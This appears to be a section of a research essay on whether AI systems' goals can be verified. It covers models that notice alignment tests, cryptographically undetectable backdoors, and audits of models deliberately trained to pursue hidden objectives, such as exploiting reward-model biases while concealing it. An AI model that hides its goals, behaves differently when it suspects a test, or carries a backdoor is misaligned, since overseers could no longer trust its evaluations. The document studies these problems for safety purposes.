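Testing more random inputs does not verify a system's goals, because the tests may never include a deliberate trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

Developers cannot convincingly stage some of the inputs that matter most. Anthropic's later models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated challenges, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from models spotting the test.

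Models may also suspect a test more often than their written output shows. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of unwritten suspicion in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

A readable architecture could offer a more direct check. If "this is a test" were a named variable, an auditor could switch it on and off and see whether the system's ranking of plans changed. The result would extend to untested situations only if the variable captured everything in the network that distinguishes tests from real use. Otherwise, a general guarantee would require a proof covering all inputs, which needs a mathematical description of both the network and the behaviour to be excluded.

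### Backdoors that full access cannot reveal

For some networks, even complete access to the weights is not enough to verify the system's goals. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With that key, the company can get the model to approve any application by changing the application slightly.

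Their first construction can add to any classifier a hidden check for a digital signature that only someone with the key can produce. An auditor who can only submit inputs and observe outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who could inspect the code might notice the signature check.

The second construction defeats that inspection too. It applies to a type of model that passes the input through many randomly chosen cosine functions and learns only how to weight the results. The company follows the training procedure faithfully but draws the random numbers from a subtly patterned distribution, so that adding one secret vector to an input shifts almost every cosine by about half a turn. Shifting a cosine by half a turn reverses its sign (the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, and the cosine of 240 degrees is −0.5). The weighted sum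 therefore changes sign as well, and a refusal becomes an approval.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from an honest one, even given the weights and the training data. The proof has several assumptions:

- The trainer is malicious and controls the random numbers used in training.
- The network is of the cosine type or, in a related construction, has a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons.
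- Certain mathematical problems used in cryptography really are hard to solve.
- The auditor has a realistic amount of computing time.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some deep networks with a random first layer. These backdoors could not be reliably detected even with unlimited computing time.

Whether a defender can learn a backdoor's trigger depends partly on how the backdoor got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too, so a secret key does not help such an attacker. But the defender's examples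 must include inputs that set off the backdoor, and access to the weights does not supply them.

These theorems concern sabotage, so they do not show that ordinary training hides a model's goals this well. They also do not cover every readable design. They do rule out a method that can certify, by inspection, that any finished network has no hidden behaviour. If the trainer is not trusted, part of the evidence has to come from the training process. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and that the trainer prove it ran the agreed procedure.

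### Audits of models with planted goals

To measure how well auditors find hidden goals, researchers can train a model to have one. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it expected a reward model, the automatic grader used in training, to score highly. They taught it about invented biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit these biases while concealing that it was doing so. The three teams of auditors with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. A fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not.

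Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an AI agent as the auditor and a new version of the model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model's odd habits all exploited known biases in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without the training data, agents succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoders were not trained on the invented documents, but they started as copies of the audited model and so may have retained some information from them.

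This is real progress in finding hidden goals, but it does little to show that a model has none. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that detects such goals 15 per cent of the time and has no false positives. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to 8.6 per cent. Ten independent audits would reduce it to about 2 per cent, but repeated audits with the same tool are not independent, because they tend to miss the same goals. In this experiment, the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, though it did mention some of the individual biases.

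The translations can also be wrong. Training rewards text that lets a second network rebuild the hidden state. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this does not penalise false additions that leave the rebuilt state unchanged. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that its descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this as evidence that the round trip from hidden state to text and back worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing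 (2026) found that more training eventually worsened performance on some auditing tests, though their changes to the method reduced the number of false claims.

Across a wider range of planted behaviours, access to the network's internals has helped less than varied prompting. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 58.0 per cent with a tool that generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered hidden states raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of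 the behaviour.

Even these results may be too optimistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in different ways, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers however it was planted. Quirks introduced during a normal stage of training were often harder to detect than those added afterwards, and quirks learned from another model's outputs were usually much harder. Goals that arise by accident in training may resemble these difficult cases more than the usual planted ones.

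All of these audits examined ordinary models, so they are not direct evidence about readable architectures. In a fair comparison, researchers would plant the same goals in readable models and ordinary models of equal ability, then have auditors who did not know the goals look for them. Some of the models should have no planted goal, so that researchers could also count false alarms. The readable models would have an advantage if auditors found more of the goals in them, and a larger one if auditors could also correctly recognize the models that had none.

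### How much to ask of interpretability

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject reverse-engineering networks part by part. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, and doubt that anyone could compress an enormous model into an explanation a person can grasp. They would rather study large-scale patterns of activity and learn to control them. Their objection is strongest against demanding a complete account of a network, which ruling out a second goal seems to require. It is weaker against a design that limits the unread path in advance, because an auditor could check the limit without understanding what passes through that path.

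In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to be highly reliable alone, and recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence. An extra layer helps only to the extent that it catches what the others miss. For example, if behavioural tests miss half of hidden goals and an internal audit independently misses 85 per cent, together they miss 42.5 per cent. If the audit finds only goals that the tests also find, together they still miss half.

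Gao and colleagues at OpenAI suggest training a sparse, readable model on a limited set of important cases, such as deception, which avoids having to make a whole frontier model sparse. An auditor would then have a small mechanism to study. However, someone has to choose the cases in advance, and the bridges between the sparse model and the frontier model must be accurate on inputs outside that set. The approach is therefore better for finding a suspected mechanism than for showing that no other exists.

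Guide Labs proposes to align models by strengthening or suppressing named concepts while the model runs. This requires knowing how the model uses each concept. If the agent in the first table has *w* = −5, suppressing "harm" raises the attack's score from −1 to 4, and the agent attacks instead of giving up. The same edit makes the harm-seeking agent less dangerous, because it no longer prefers attacking to the honest solution.

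*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets the most demanding standard. It calls for a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification. Such a proof would cover untested inputs, as long as the world model described them correctly, and it might not require anyone to read the network. But the hard question about labels also applies to the world model and the specification, which have to define harm and the people who can suffer it. If the world model classified a real maintainer as a simulated character, the attack could go ahead even with a valid proof.
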